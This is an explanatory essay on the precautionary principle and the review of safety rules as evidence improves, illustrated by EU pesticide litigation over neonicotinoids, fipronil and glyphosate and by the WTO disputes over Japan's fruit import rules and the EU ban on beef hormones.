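# The precautionary principle and the revision of safety rules when new evidence arrives

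## What the precautionary principle says and where it came from

The precautionary principle is the rule that a lack of scientific certainty about a serious possible harm is not a reason to delay protective measures. Governments apply it mostly to the environment, food, chemicals and health, and it is part of European Union (EU) law. The EU version also requires officials who restrict something on incomplete evidence to review the restriction as the evidence improves, a condition that gets less attention.

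In an invented case, laboratory tests suggest that a coating for food packaging disturbs the hormones of rats. Nobody knows how much of the coating passes into food, or whether people react as rats do. The regulator bans it from baby-food packaging and tells the manufacturers to measure how much ends up in the food. Three years later, the measurements show that almost none passes into cold food, but a good deal passes into food heated in the package. The regulator lifts the ban for jars of baby food served cold, keeps it for pouches that parents warm up, and extends it to microwave meals for adults.

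### Uncertainty, and two ways of being wrong

The regulator in this story faced uncertainty, which specialists distinguish from risk. *The precautionary principle*, a research paper for the European Parliament (Bourguignon, 2015), defines risk as the likelihood of harm from exposure to a hazard. Under uncertainty, harm looks likely but nobody knows the probabilities. Bourguignon adds a worse condition, ignorance, in which nobody even knows what the effects might be.

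If the regulator had known that the coating would make one child in 50,000 ill, it could have weighed that figure against the coating's usefulness. Lawyers call this prevention, and it needs no special principle. Precaution applies when no such figure exists. The OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* takes this distinction from the economists Christian Gollier and Nicolas Treich, who say that prevention manages risk, while precaution manages the wait for better scientific information. The two are hard to separate in practice because nearly every scientific finding is somewhat uncertain.

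Anyone who decides during that wait risks either a false alarm, which means restricting something that turns out to be safe, or a missed danger, which means failing to restrict something that turns out to be harmful. Leaded petrol is the textbook case of a missed danger. As Bourguignon recounts, refiners added lead to petrol from the 1920s to the 1990s, and researchers have since associated childhood exposure with brain damage and cognitive disorders. Missed dangers are easier to discover than false alarms because people eventually fall ill. A false alarm can go unnoticed indefinitely unless someone deliberately keeps studying the banned product, because the ban also ends the use that might have shown it was harmless.

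### From German clean-air law to Rio and Maastricht

The principle's German name, *Vorsorgeprinzip*, means roughly "foresight principle". O'Riordan, in *The precaution principle in environmental management*, traces it to West German politics in the early 1970s, when a coalition of Social Democrats and Free Democrats was drawing up an environmental programme. The interior minister argued that the state should not react to visible damage but should prevent future damage by planning. (Sweden has a claim to have got there first. According to the OECD, its Environmental Protection Act of 1969 let authorities act on a mere risk, provided that the risk was not too remote.)

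The precautionary principle entered German law with the clean-air and noise act of March 1974. *Federal Immissions Control Act* (Umweltbundesamt, the German Environment Agency) reproduces the act's purpose clause, which covers both protecting against harmful effects and preventing them from arising. In a report to parliament, the federal government explained that environmental policy goes beyond averting imminent dangers and repairing damage (Bundesregierung, 1978). The act had made precaution a binding goal in addition to protection from harm. One practical result was that emission limits were tied to the state of the art in technology, so plants had to cut emissions according to what modern equipment could achieve.

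The act required that report, in which the government had to tell each new parliament how pollution was developing, what research was under way into its effects and what the research cost. The government added its own chapter on adapting the law to new scientific findings. So one of the first precautionary statutes already included a duty to report regularly on pollution and research, but that duty did not oblige anyone to change a limit.

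The principle spread from Germany through the conferences of the North Sea states. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *The Precautionary Principle* (1998) collects the conference texts, and the wording becomes stronger from one to the next. In 1987 ministers accepted that protecting the sea "may require action" before there is absolutely clear evidence of a causal link. In 1990 they committed to act against persistent, toxic substances "even where there is no scientific evidence to prove a causal link".

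The dispute over algal blooms, which sewage and farm run-off may feed, shows what this meant in practice. The British government held that the science did not justify the cost of removing nutrients from waste water. In 1990 it nevertheless joined the other North Sea states in promising cuts of up to 50 per cent by 1995, and it committed itself to a $2.5 billion sewage-treatment programme. O'Riordan takes this as evidence that precaution is partly political, because a country that shares a sea has to be seen to carry its share of the burden.

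Two texts from 1992 then gave the principle its standing. One was the Maastricht Treaty, which European governments signed on 7 February and which came into force on 1 November 1993, according to CVCE's *The Treaty on European Union (1992)*. The treaty based the Union's environmental policy on the precautionary principle without defining it. The provision is now in Article 191 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, still without a definition.

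Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, adopted at a conference in Brazil on 14 June 1992, remains the best-known formulation of the precautionary principle. Under it, states may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective steps to prevent environmental damage that could be serious or irreversible. Ministers from Europe and North America had agreed on an almost identical sentence in Bergen in 1990, but without the word "cost-effective" or Rio's proviso that states apply precaution according to their capabilities.

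### Weak and strong versions

Principle 15 is the usual example of a weak version, in which uncertainty does not excuse inaction. A government may still decide against a measure for other reasons, such as its cost. In a strong version, nothing goes ahead until its promoters have shown that it is safe. The OECD contrasts the Rio Declaration with the Wingspread Statement, which a meeting of scholars and environmentalists issued in 1998. Wingspread imposes a duty to act despite uncertainty and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity, meaning that they must produce the evidence and the decision goes against them if they do not.

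Plenty of formulations lie in between, and the OECD cites a count of at least 19 definitions, which is one reason why critics call the principle vague. Morag-Levine (2014), in *The History of Precaution*, offers a cut that I find missing from many shorter accounts

Some versions of the precautionary principle permit regulators to act on incomplete proof, while others urge them to. Much of the quarrel between the United States and the EU in the early 2000s, over hormones in beef and genetically modified crops among other things, was about permission, specifically how much discretion regulators should have and how far judges should defer to them.

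The choice of version also determines what happens to a rule later. Under a weak version, the authority has to keep showing reasonable grounds for concern, and the case for the restriction ends if new evidence removes those grounds. Under a strong version, the restriction is the default and stays in place if nobody does the studies. German practice combines elements of both. According to *Precautionary principle* (2021), published by the German Environment Agency (Umweltbundesamt), the state needs plausible or serious indications of a risk before it acts, and the party causing the risk then has to refute them.

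### The Communication of 2000

The treaty did not define the principle, so in April 1999 the Council, where the ministers of the member states meet, urged the European Commission to write clear guidelines on how it should work. Three commissioners presented the result on 2 February 2000, according to CORDIS's *Communication on precautionary principle now adopted*. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) is guidance and does not change the law, but it is still the fullest official account of the process.

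The Commission extended the principle beyond the environment to human, animal and plant health. It also wanted to stop governments from using precaution as a cover for protectionism, and so it set an entry test. Officials must have identified a potentially harmful effect, and a scientific evaluation must have failed to determine the risk with sufficient certainty. If they then decide to act, the measure should meet six conditions:

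1. It is proportional to the level of protection that society has chosen, and does not aim at zero risk.
2. It does not discriminate between comparable situations.
3. It is consistent with measures in similar areas where the data are complete.
4. It rests on an examination of the benefits and costs of acting and of not acting, including costs that are not economic.
5. It is subject to review in the light of new scientific data.
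6. It can assign responsibility for producing the evidence that a fuller risk assessment needs.

Some accounts list only five conditions. EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, the EU's official summary, covers the burden of proof under a separate heading, as the Commission does in the body of the document. The first four conditions govern what a measure contains when officials adopt it. Review and responsibility for evidence govern how it is handled afterwards, and these two conditions make the principle a means of revision.

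The European Commission wrote that a precautionary measure should stay in place as long as the data are incomplete or inconclusive and the risk still seems too high to impose on society. The first condition is scientific and can change with better data, while the second is political and can change with how much risk a society will accept. The Commission tied the duration of a measure to the development of knowledge rather than to a fixed period, though it allowed that new findings might require change by a particular deadline. A ten-year-old ban is therefore out of date if the gap in knowledge that justified it has closed, not simply because of its age.

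Responsibility for evidence determines who pays for the missing research. EU law requires approval before sale for medicines, pesticides and food additives. Legislators treat these products as hazardous until the companies have done the scientific work to show otherwise, which applies the strong version of the principle to a limited list of goods. For most other products, consumers or public authorities have to demonstrate the danger. A precautionary measure may shift that burden to the producer or importer, but the Commission insisted on deciding this case by case and refused to make it a general rule. It reasoned partly that a company that wants to sell a product has a motive to finance the research. That motive is also a reason for someone else to check the results, and it may be absent for an old chemical that no single company profits from.

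Critics argue, in one of the objections the OECD collects, that the Commission assumed authorities can easily reverse a precautionary decision when new findings appear, and ignored the stigma that a restriction can leave on a technology.

### The revision cycle

The guidelines describe a cycle, although the Commission did not draw it as one. It begins when something raises a suspicion of harm, such as the rat tests in the invented case. Scientists then attempt a four-part assessment. They identify the hazard, relate the dose to the effect, estimate people's exposure, and combine these to estimate how probable and severe the harm is. For the coating, they cannot complete the third part because nobody has measured exposure. They should report that gap and name the research that would fill it.

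Politicians and officials then decide whether to act, a decision the European Commission called "eminently political". They may do nothing, fund a study, warn the public, or impose a restriction. Officials should take account of a minority view among scientists if the people who hold it are credible. A restriction adopted under uncertainty is called a provisional measure and must be reviewed as evidence comes in.

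Research continues while the measure is in force, and at some point a review compares the new results with the original reasons for the measure. A review trigger is an event or finding that allows or obliges a regulator to start such a review. The regulator can then tighten, keep or lift the rule, and in the coating case it did all three for different kinds of packaging. If the research confirms the harm and estimates its probability, the restriction may well stay, but it then counts as ordinary prevention rather than precaution.

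The start of the review is the least clearly defined step in the cycle. The Commission asked for periodic reviews but set no interval and named no official who must begin one. The World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health is hardly more exact, calling for review "within a reasonable period of time".

Four EU bodies do most of this work. The European Commission, the Union's executive, proposes laws and makes many of the decisions to approve, restrict or ban products. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which the EU set up two years after the Communication, assesses risks in food, animal feed and pesticides and advises the Commission, but does not ban products itself. The General Court, known until 2009 as the Court of First Instance, hears challenges by companies and others to the decisions of EU institutions. The Court of Justice decides appeals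 from the General Court on points of law and tells national courts how to interpret EU law.

The EU courts gave the principle much of its legal force. In 1998, ruling on the export ban on British beef during the BSE ("mad cow disease") crisis, the Court of Justice held that institutions may protect health without waiting until the reality and seriousness of a risk are fully apparent. In 2002 the Court of First Instance called precaution a general principle of Community law, in a judgment that Bourguignon quotes. But where an institution has broad discretion, the courts ask only whether it made a manifest error, misused its powers or clearly exceeded them. This leaves most of the judgement about new evidence with the Commission and its scientific advisers.

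## How much new evidence it takes to reopen a rule

EU pesticide law is more specific than the Communication of 2000 about what can trigger a review. Article 21 of the 2009 pesticide regulation governs the review of an approval before it expires, and two courts interpreted it between 2013 and 2021 in a dispute about insecticides and bees. Under their rulings, the Commission can review an approval without any new evidence. It needs more to restrict the product, but much less than proof of harm.

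### The bee studies and the restrictions of 2013

Neonicotinoids are insecticides that a plant absorbs and carries through its tissues, so traces reach its nectar and pollen. According to the EU General Court's judgment in *Bayer CropScience v Commission* (2018), the EU approved three of them between 2006 and 2008: clothianidin and imidacloprid, which Bayer sells, and Syngenta's thiamethoxam. Each is an active substance, the ingredient of a pesticide that acts on the pest. The Commission approves active substances for the whole Union, and member states then authorise the products that contain them.

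In 2008 and 2009, misuse of these pesticides led to losses of honeybee colonies, and the affected countries imposed their own restrictions. The Commission tightened the conditions of approval in 2010. In March 2011, it asked EFSA to re-examine the standard scheme for assessing how pesticides affect bees.

On 30 March 2012, *Science* published two experiments on doses too small to kill a bee outright. In France, Henry and colleagues used radio-frequency tags to record individual honeybees leaving and returning to the hive. Many of the bees exposed to thiamethoxam failed to find their way home, and the losses were heavy enough to raise the risk of colony collapse. In Britain, Whitehorn and colleagues gave imidacloprid to bumblebee colonies, which then grew more slowly than untreated ones. *Court Upholds Restrictions on Neonicotinoids* (Bozzini and Stokes, 2018) cites the study's finding that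 the treated colonies also produced 85 per cent fewer new queens. Schneider and colleagues had reported in January that honeybees foraged less after small doses of imidacloprid or clothianidin.

On 3 April, the Commission asked EFSA whether the doses in the experiments matched those bees encounter in European fields. On 25 April, before EFSA had answered, the Commission asked for updated risk assessments by the end of the year.

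On 1 June, EFSA reported that the concentrations in the experiments were higher than those normally found in nectar, and that the bees had probably taken in more per hour than they would in a field (with some exceptions for clothianidin). Over a whole day, however, a bee in the field might take in more clothianidin or thiamethoxam than the experimenters had given. EFSA wanted further research at other exposure levels. It also warned that it might miss the December deadline, and in July the Commission narrowed the task to the three substances and their use on seeds and in granules.

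In conclusions published on 16 January 2013, EFSA found a high acute risk to bees from dust that drifts off treated seed during sowing, and from residues in the nectar and pollen of oilseed rape, cotton and sunflowers. For thiamethoxam on maize, it also found a high acute risk from guttation, the droplets of sap that plants exude. EFSA had a longer list of things it could not determine, which covered the long-term survival of colonies, the danger to other pollinators, and residues in honeydew and in the next crop on the same field.

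Representatives of the member states twice failed to reach the necessary majority for or against a restriction, so the Commission adopted one itself on 24 May 2013. It banned the three substances on about 100 crops, including maize, oilseed rape, soya and sunflowers, with exceptions for greenhouses and for spraying after flowering. It also banned all use by amateurs and promised to begin a review of new scientific information within two years. After a second review, which according to Bozzini and Stokes covered hundreds of papers, the Commission tightened the rules again in May 2018. Agence Europe's *General Court stresses principle of precaution to justify restrictions* reports that from the end of that year farmers could use the three substances only in permanent greenhouses.

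Bayer and Syngenta had gone to court in August 2013. They lost in the General Court in May 2018, and Bayer alone appealed.

### Starting a review

Bayer argued that the bee studies contained nothing new. It said the French experiment was novel mainly in its use of radio tags. The General Court took the argument seriously because it read Article 21 as requiring new scientific knowledge before a review could begin. It therefore had to define "new".

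The court measured newness from the last official assessment of the substance, rather than from what scientists knew just before a study was published. Otherwise a danger discovered gradually would never count, since no single finding need be alarming. A more reliable measurement of a known effect also qualifies as new evidence, because it makes the old finding more certain. Mere repetition, unfounded supposition and political considerations do not qualify. Bayer's own evidence weakened its case. The company had commissioned a comparison of 35 studies to show that the tagging experiments added nothing new, but 21 of the 35 dated from after the official assessments, and the comparison itself described the tags as a more precise way of measuring effects on individual bees.

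All this turned out to be unnecessary. In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Bayer CropScience and Bayer v Commission* (2021), the judges held that the General Court had set the bar too high. Article 21 opens by letting the Commission review an approval "at any time" and attaches no condition. New knowledge matters when a member state asks for the review, but the Commission can act on its own initiative without it. The correction was no help to Bayer, which was complaining that the Commission had too little of something it did not need. (Commentary from between the two judgments, including that of Bozzini and Stokes, still gives the stricter rule.)

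A bar this low is easy to defend because opening a review takes nothing away from the producer. The conditions for changing the approval at the end of the review protect the producer. A review may unsettle customers and investors, but that is a poor reason to forbid a regulator to examine the evidence.

A review can also go beyond the question that started it. The bee studies concerned lost bees and missing queens at sub-lethal doses, whereas the 2013 restrictions rested largely on EFSA's finding of acute, lethal risks. Bayer called the studies a pretext. The General Court replied that Article 21 does not confine a review to its original question, and that officials who found a different danger during a review would otherwise have to open a second procedure to deal with it.

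### Changing an approval

The Commission can restrict or withdraw an approval only after concluding that the substance no longer meets the legal criteria. For bees, use of the pesticide must either expose honeybees to only negligible amounts of it or have no unacceptable effects on colony survival and development. Legislators wrote that test into the 2009 regulation, after the EU had approved all three neonicotinoids under looser wording.

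A company that applies for approval of a substance carries the burden of proof. When the Commission reviews an approval before it expires, the Commission carries the burden first. It only has to supply "solid and convincing evidence" that reasonably raises doubts about whether the substance meets the criteria, and does not have to settle the scientific question. The Court of Justice held that the burden then returns to the producer, who has to show that the substance meets the criteria.

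The court applied the same standard to approved and unapproved substances, rejecting Bayer's argument for a stricter standard for substances that had already been fully assessed. That seems right on the facts of this case, because the earlier studies had not covered every route by which bees are exposed to the insecticide, and they could hardly outweigh new findings about routes that nobody had examined. Bayer's argument has some merit, since an earlier clean result is evidence of safety. It would be stronger where the old studies did cover the danger in question, but the judgment makes little allowance for it.

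The evidence can come from any scientific or technical source. Bayer argued that EFSA should have followed the official guidance on bee testing in force at the time. EFSA had relied on its own opinion of May 2012, which identified weaknesses in that guidance. For a new application, the regulation requires EFSA to use the guidance available when the company applied. The Court of Justice found no such requirement for a review, whose conclusion may rest on any new scientific knowledge, whatever document it comes from. Reviewers limited to the old test protocol could find only the dangers it was designed to detect.

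The standard excludes guesswork, and the General Court's ruling on leaf sprays shows roughly how much support an assumption needs. EFSA had assessed only seed treatments and granules, yet the Commission restricted spraying too. The court allowed this only so far as the Commission could reasonably assume that sprays posed similar risks. It did not accept one suggested mechanism, that the substances travel down through the plant from the sprayed leaves, because the studies on both sides were weak. It found the assumption sufficiently supported by the other mechanism, in which spray lands on the soil, the roots take it up and the plant distributes it.

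The ban on amateur use rested on less evidence. Neither side had established how often amateurs misuse insecticides. Bayer said a survey showed that some 80 per cent of people read the label always or most of the time, but the judges found that the figure in the copy Bayer had filed was 66 per cent. They held that the other 34 per cent, together with the high toxicity of the substances, justified a ban that covered even indoor use.

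Most of the companies' favourable evidence was monitoring data collected over years from real fields and hives. Bayer reasoned that although a correlation does not prove a cause, the absence of any correlation rules one out. But weather, disease or neighbouring crops can hide a real effect as easily as they can produce a false one. The General Court concluded that monitoring without a control group may reveal a risk but can never demonstrate its absence. This slightly overstates the difference, because the same uncontrolled factors also weaken monitoring that appears to show harm, and a large programme that repeatedly finds nothing still limits how big the harm can be. The court partly conceded this by saying that such data could cast doubt on the bee studies without refuting them. In practice, a company that wants to rebut a suspicion has to pay for controlled field experiments, and the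 Commission had not left time for any.

### Acting before the assessment is complete

Bayer's most serious complaint was that EFSA's assessment was rushed. EFSA had eight months to complete it, and only five after the Commission settled its final scope. There was no agreed method yet for field tests that would answer the new questions about bees, so EFSA relied mainly on laboratory tests. These often can't rule out a risk that a field test might later dismiss, so a hurried assessment can lead regulators to restrict something safe.

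The General Court accepted that the deadline might have left EFSA unable to rule out risks that did not exist, and that a later deadline could have avoided this. It upheld the restrictions anyway. The judges wrote that a measure that later proves too cautious does not breach the precautionary principle, because that possibility is inherent in the principle.

The court then estimated how long a better assessment would have taken. New guidance on bee testing could not apply for about two years, and field studies would need one or two growing seasons after that, which made four years in all. If the companies had started from a draft of the guidance, the delay might have shrunk to between two and a half and three years. Against this the judges set the colony losses of 2008 and 2009, the worrying experiments and the dependence of crops on pollinators. They asked only whether the Commission had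 made a manifest error in refusing to wait, and found that it had not. (Whether the better data would have been worth the wait is a different question, and one that economists can at least try to calculate.)

On appeal, Bayer argued that the Commission could not lawfully amend an approval without a comprehensive assessment. The Court of Justice answered that nobody can demand an exhaustive assessment while the science is uncertain. Ongoing studies that might change the assessment do not on their own justify postponing a restriction. The producer has a right to comment, but this does not include time for new experiments. Bayer formally had nine days to respond to EFSA's conclusions, although it had held a near-identical draft since 20 December. Bayer submitted its comments with a 1,000-page study, which Commission staff read but EFSA did not.

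Later events mostly support the Commission's decision. EFSA finished the guidance in July 2013, but the Commission and some member states disagreed over it, and they had still not formally approved it when the General Court held its hearings in February 2017. A regulator that waited for agreed field tests would still have been waiting then, nearly five years after the bee studies. The second review led to a stricter rule, and Bayer did not challenge the 2018 regulations on its two substances. This suggests that the 2013 restrictions responded to a real risk, but it does not prove it, because the legal test allows a restriction when doubt persists.

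The companies' best argument comes from the same history. They told the court that they could not know which experiments to run until the guidance existed, and the Commission did not dispute this. The law required the companies to dispel a doubt, while the public authorities responsible for saying what would dispel it could not agree among themselves. Acting quickly may still have been right, but the companies suffered from a delay that was largely not their doing.

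Bozzini and Stokes also criticise the court's reasoning because judges review the scientific assessment of a risk differently from the political response to it, and the Commission's deadline did not fit that division. By deciding when the assessment had to end, officials made a political choice that also determined which evidence could enter it. Bozzini and Stokes found gaps in the selection of evidence as well. EFSA said that it had considered "some literature data", but they saw no sign of the kind of systematic search that its own guidelines prescribe for new approvals. The court held that Article 21 requires no such search but insisted that a review must use the best available science, and it is unclear how a regulator can be sure of having that science without searching for it.

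### Fipronil and the duty to look at costs

The General Court struck down most of the restrictions on fipronil, a BASF insecticide from a different chemical family, on the same day it upheld similar restrictions on neonicotinoids. The Commission had imposed the fipronil restrictions without first assessing their impact, according to *The General Court confirms the validity of the restrictions* (General Court of the European Union, 2018).

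In the neonicotinoid case, the Commission had done little to assess the effects of a ban. The companies had commissioned a study of what a ban would do to farming, jobs and the environment. An internal note to the responsible commissioner in January 2013 summarised the study's main results in an annex and added that the Commission had no complete overview of the alternative products. The General Court ruled that this was enough, because the Commission had acquainted itself with the likely effects and taken them into account. The Communication of 2000 prescribes no format for weighing benefits and costs, and precise figures are usually impossible when the danger is uncertain.

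The court also relied on the fact that Germany, France, Italy and Slovenia had suspended some uses for years and reported no ill effects. Syngenta fairly objected that "if one does not look one will not find". The judges answered that member states had discussed the plan with the Commission several times and would have mentioned any serious harm. But a lack of reports is weak evidence about a countervailing risk, meaning a danger that the restriction itself creates. Both companies alleged such a risk, warning that farmers would return to older chemicals and spray more often, as TRT World reported.

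The court accepted a short summary of an industry study as sufficient, but it did not accept the absence of any prior impact assessment. BASF gained little in practice. The ban on selling fipronil-treated seed survived because BASF did not sell such seed and so could not challenge that part. The company had already decided not to seek renewal of fipronil as a seed treatment, according to Agri-Pulse's *European court backs neonicotinoid restrictions*.

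It is unclear how much of this duty remains. Bozzini and Stokes point out that the Commission's internal guidelines of 2017 call for an impact assessment whenever officials invoke the precautionary principle. But the Court of Justice said in 2021 that the pesticide regulation requires only a risk assessment, and it did not decide whether Article 21 creates a separate duty to weigh the effects of acting and not acting. A company in BASF's position might find it harder to win today.

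### Who can force a review

Article 21 requires the Commission to take a member state's request for a review into account, but the Commission decides whether to begin one. The article does not mention citizens or campaign groups. Their main option is the Aarhus Regulation, which lets them ask an EU institution to re-examine its own decision for breaches of environmental law. If the institution refuses, they can challenge the refusal in court.

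Antidote Europe, a campaign group, tried this with the weedkiller glyphosate. The European Law Blog recounts the history. The EU first approved glyphosate in 2002. In 2015, the World Health Organization's International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) classified it as "probably carcinogenic to humans", but EFSA and the European Chemicals Agency, which classifies hazardous chemicals for the EU, saw no need for a cancer classification. The EU re-approved glyphosate in 2017. That year, a European Citizens' Initiative called for a ban, and the Commission refused, relying on the EU agencies' work. It relied on them again in 2023, when it renewed the approval until 2033.

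Renewal follows a different procedure from an Article 21 review, but it raises the same question of whether a respected body's finding of danger obliges the regulator to reconsider. Antidote said that it did. Its request cited the IARC classification and the precautionary principle, and complained that the producers had relied on animal tests without the justification required by the regulation. The Commission rejected the request in June 2024. On cancer, it replied that Antidote had relied only on IARC and that other authorities had reached a different view.

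On 4 November 2026 the General Court dismissed Antidote's action as partly inadmissible and partly unfounded. Under the case law described by the European Law Blog, a group requesting internal review must present facts or legal arguments that raise "substantial" doubts about the institution's assessment. In court, it can challenge only the refusal of its request, not the underlying approval. It cannot introduce grounds or evidence missing from its original request, and it can expand on its original arguments only if the additions are closely linked to them.

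The standard sounds much like the one the Commission faces when it restricts a pesticide, since both depend on reasonable or substantial doubt. But the Commission can start at any time, can use any scientific source and has broad discretion in assessing it. A campaign group has to overcome that discretion, and it cannot add evidence after the day it submits its request. A cancer study published in 2025 could not have helped Antidote in a 2026 judgment, because the Commission or a member state would have had to take the study up.

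The judges have some reason for the restriction. Without it, a group could submit a request with little evidence, wait for the refusal and then present its full case to a court that has no toxicologists. The rule also stops groups from avoiding the ordinary limits on who may sue over an EU decision. But it also keeps out evidence that did not exist when the group wrote its request, even though the duty of review is meant for such evidence.

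Campaigners have won other pesticide cases. In November 2025 the General Court ruled that the Commission may not extend expiring approvals automatically, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Plant protection products* (2025), although the Commission had by then taken most of the renewal decisions. In a case on the insecticide cypermethrin, EFSA had identified no safe use under realistic conditions, but the Commission renewed the approval on the assumption that farmers could cut spray drift by 99 per cent. PAN Europe, the network that brought the case, reports in *EU highest Court declares toxic insecticide cypermethrin illegally re-approved* that the judges would not let the Commission depart from EFSA's conclusions without strong, evidence-based reasons.

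EFSA's findings supported the campaigners in that case but went against Antidote over glyphosate. An outsider's best chance of reopening a decision may therefore be to persuade the agency before the Commission decides. In a separate action against the glyphosate renewal, described in PAN Europe's *Next step*, PAN Europe and five other groups allege that the Commission and its scientific agencies excluded or played down studies that reported harm.

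## Temporary restrictions and the duty to investigate

When the Commission restricted the neonicotinoids in 2013, it promised to begin reviewing new scientific information within two years. Food law requires this kind of review. Article 7 of the EU's General Food Law and Article 5.7 of the World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on food, animal and plant health measures both let a government restrict a product on incomplete evidence, as long as it treats the restriction as temporary and reviews it later. Neither text specifies what should happen if nobody does the research.

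### The two provisions

Under Article 7 of the European Union's food law, *Regulation (EC) No 178/2002*, officials may adopt provisional measures when they have assessed the available information and found a possible harm to health, but scientific uncertainty persists. The measures apply while officials wait for the information needed for a fuller risk assessment. They must be proportionate and may restrict trade no more than the chosen level of health protection requires. Officials must review them within a reasonable period, which depends on the nature of the risk and the kind of research needed to resolve the uncertainty. They should therefore review a ban that awaits a six-week residue test much sooner than one that awaits a twenty-year cancer study.

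Unlike Article 7, Article 5.7 of the WTO agreement specifies who must do the research. Articles 2.2 and 5.1 ordinarily require governments to base such measures on a risk assessment and not to keep them without sufficient scientific evidence. According to Prevost (2005), negotiators added Article 5.7 because governments generally regard temporary action on incomplete evidence as legitimate. It allows a government to act provisionally on the evidence it has when that evidence is insufficient, but the government must then seek the missing information and review the measure within a reasonable period.

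### Japan's fruit and the four conditions

The first real test of Article 5.7, which Lang (2008) describes in *Provisional measures under Article 5.7 of the WTO's Agreement*, concerned Japan's measures against the codling moth, an orchard pest. Japan banned imports of apples, cherries, walnuts and several other crops, but would lift the ban if the exporting country proposed a treatment that protected Japan equally well, typically fumigation combined with cold storage. Once the exporter had proved the treatment on one variety of apple, it had to run further tests for every additional variety. The United States objected that there was no evidence that variety made a difference, and that a rule in force for 48 years could hardly count as provisional.

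WTO panels hear such complaints first, and the Appellate Body heard appeals on points of law. In *Japan – Agricultural Products* (1999), the Appellate Body drew four conditions from Article 5.7. It explained some of them more fully in *United States – Continued Suspension* (2008), a report on hormones in beef.

1. The relevant scientific evidence is insufficient, meaning that it does not allow an adequate risk assessment, even one without numbers. Disagreement among scientists does not meet this condition by itself, because a government may base an ordinary risk assessment on a respectable minority view.
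2. The measure rests on the available pertinent information. There has to be some evidence of a risk, and a rational connection between that evidence and the measure.
3. The government seeks the additional information necessary for a more objective assessment. It does not have to obtain any particular result, but the information must bear on the risk in question. The government should be able to say what is missing and how it plans to find it.
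4. The government reviews the measure within a reasonable period, which depends partly on how hard the information is to get.

A measure that fails any one of these conditions is inconsistent with Article 5.7. Japan failed the last two. The information it had collected did not address whether the treatment worked differently on different varieties. The panel had found that this would be relatively easy to investigate, so Japan had taken too long, even though its duty to review the rule dated only from 1 January 1995. The EU, which had a ban of its own to defend, took part as a third party and argued that four years was not an unreasonable time.

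### The ban on six hormones

The EU, which litigated at the WTO as the European Communities, banned the use of hormones to fatten cattle in 1988 and extended the ban to imported beef from 1 January 1989. The dispute concerned six hormones. Oestradiol-17β, testosterone and progesterone occur naturally in the body, while trenbolone acetate, zeranol and melengestrol acetate are synthetic. *Hormones in Bovine Meat*, a European Commission background paper from 2001, reports that the United States retaliated with duties of 100 per cent on about $93 million of European exports a year, then withdrew them in 1996 after the EU challenged them at the WTO. By then the United States and Canada had begun a case against the ban itself.

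At that stage, the EU maintained that the evidence was good enough for a risk assessment and did not defend the ban as provisional. Its opponents later quoted this position against it. In January 1998 the Appellate Body ruled against the EU on a fairly narrow ground. The EU's studies showed that the hormones posed a general risk of cancer, but did not examine the residues left in meat from treated cattle. For melengestrol acetate, the EU had presented no risk assessment at all. The Appellate Body held that the precautionary principle could not replace a risk assessment, although Article 5.7 reflects the principle. It also confirmed that a government may choose its own level of protection and may assess a risk without putting a number on it.

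The EU had until 13 May 1999 to comply. The Commission had ordered 17 studies in early 1998, and at the end of that year it asked its scientific committee on veterinary measures for a new assessment. The committee's working group of nine specialists included four scientists from the United States. In its opinion, which came out on 30 April 1999, the committee concluded that oestradiol should count as a complete carcinogen, which can both start tumours and promote their growth. It identified a risk from the other five hormones but found too little data to estimate its size. It could not set a safe threshold for any of the six. It was most concerned about children before puberty, whose bodies make very little of these hormones.

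The Commission's studies began before the committee had listed the gaps in knowledge, so they were not designed to fill those gaps, and the Commission acknowledged that many questions would remain open. Two of the studies were still useful for border control because they showed that beef the United States exported as hormone-free contained residues above the permitted levels, as well as hormones prohibited in the United States itself.

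The EU missed the deadline. From the summer of 1999 the United States and Canada imposed new duties of 100 per cent. WTO arbitrators had limited these duties to US$116.8 million of trade a year for the United States and Can$11.3 million for Canada.

The European Union's *Directive 2003/74/EC* (2003) then divided the ban in two. The prohibition on oestradiol for fattening cattle remained permanent, while the prohibition on the other five hormones became provisional under Article 7 of the General Food Law. Exporters still could not sell the EU beef from cattle treated with any of the six, but the legal justification had changed. The EU now claimed to have a proper risk assessment for oestradiol and too little evidence to complete one for the other five.

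The directive obliges the Commission to seek additional information on the five hormones "from all possible sources" and to keep the ban under regular review. It sets no date for this, although it sets dates for other things. Vets could use oestradiol to bring livestock into heat only until 14 October 2006, and the Commission had two years to report on alternatives to oestradiol for two diseases of the womb in cattle.

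### When sufficient evidence becomes insufficient again

The United States and Canada kept their duties in place after the 2003 directive, and the EU challenged them. The EU argued that there was too little evidence for a risk assessment of the five hormones. But JECFA, an expert committee of two United Nations agencies, had already assessed all five, and international standards existed for four. The EU therefore had to explain why the evidence was insufficient for its own assessment.

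Both sides accepted that new findings can make old evidence insufficient. The United States gave the example of a newly discovered way people might be exposed, and Canada gave the example of harm at lower doses than previously seen. They disagreed about how much new evidence it takes. In March 2008 the panel required a "critical mass" of new evidence that called into question the fundamental precepts of previous knowledge. Applying that test, it found that the EU had not shown the evidence to be insufficient.

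The Appellate Body reversed this in October. It described scientific change as a spectrum from marginal advances, which leave the old evidence sufficient, to paradigm shifts, which are so rare that a government required to wait for one could almost never use Article 5.7. It set the threshold in between. New evidence from a qualified and respected source must cast doubt on whether the existing body of evidence still allows a sufficiently objective assessment of the risk. The new evidence need not refute the old assessment or be good enough to support a new one. The mere possibility of further research is not enough, since more research is always possible.

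Before the Appellate Body ruled, Lang had proposed much the same test, that a regulator should have good reason to doubt that the earlier evidence was reliable or conclusive. The test also resembles the reasonable-doubt standard that the EU courts later applied to the neonicotinoids.

One study shows how much depended on the choice of test. In 1994 Klein and colleagues published a method of measuring oestradiol that was 100 times more sensitive than the usual one. Using it, they found much less of the hormone in children before puberty than scientists had assumed. If they were right, a residue that had seemed trivial compared with a child's own hormones might not be. Sippell, one of the panel's experts, called the method a quantum leap. Boobis, another of the experts, answered that nobody had adequately validated it. He accepted that boys' levels were lower than previously thought, but not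 as low as Klein had reported.

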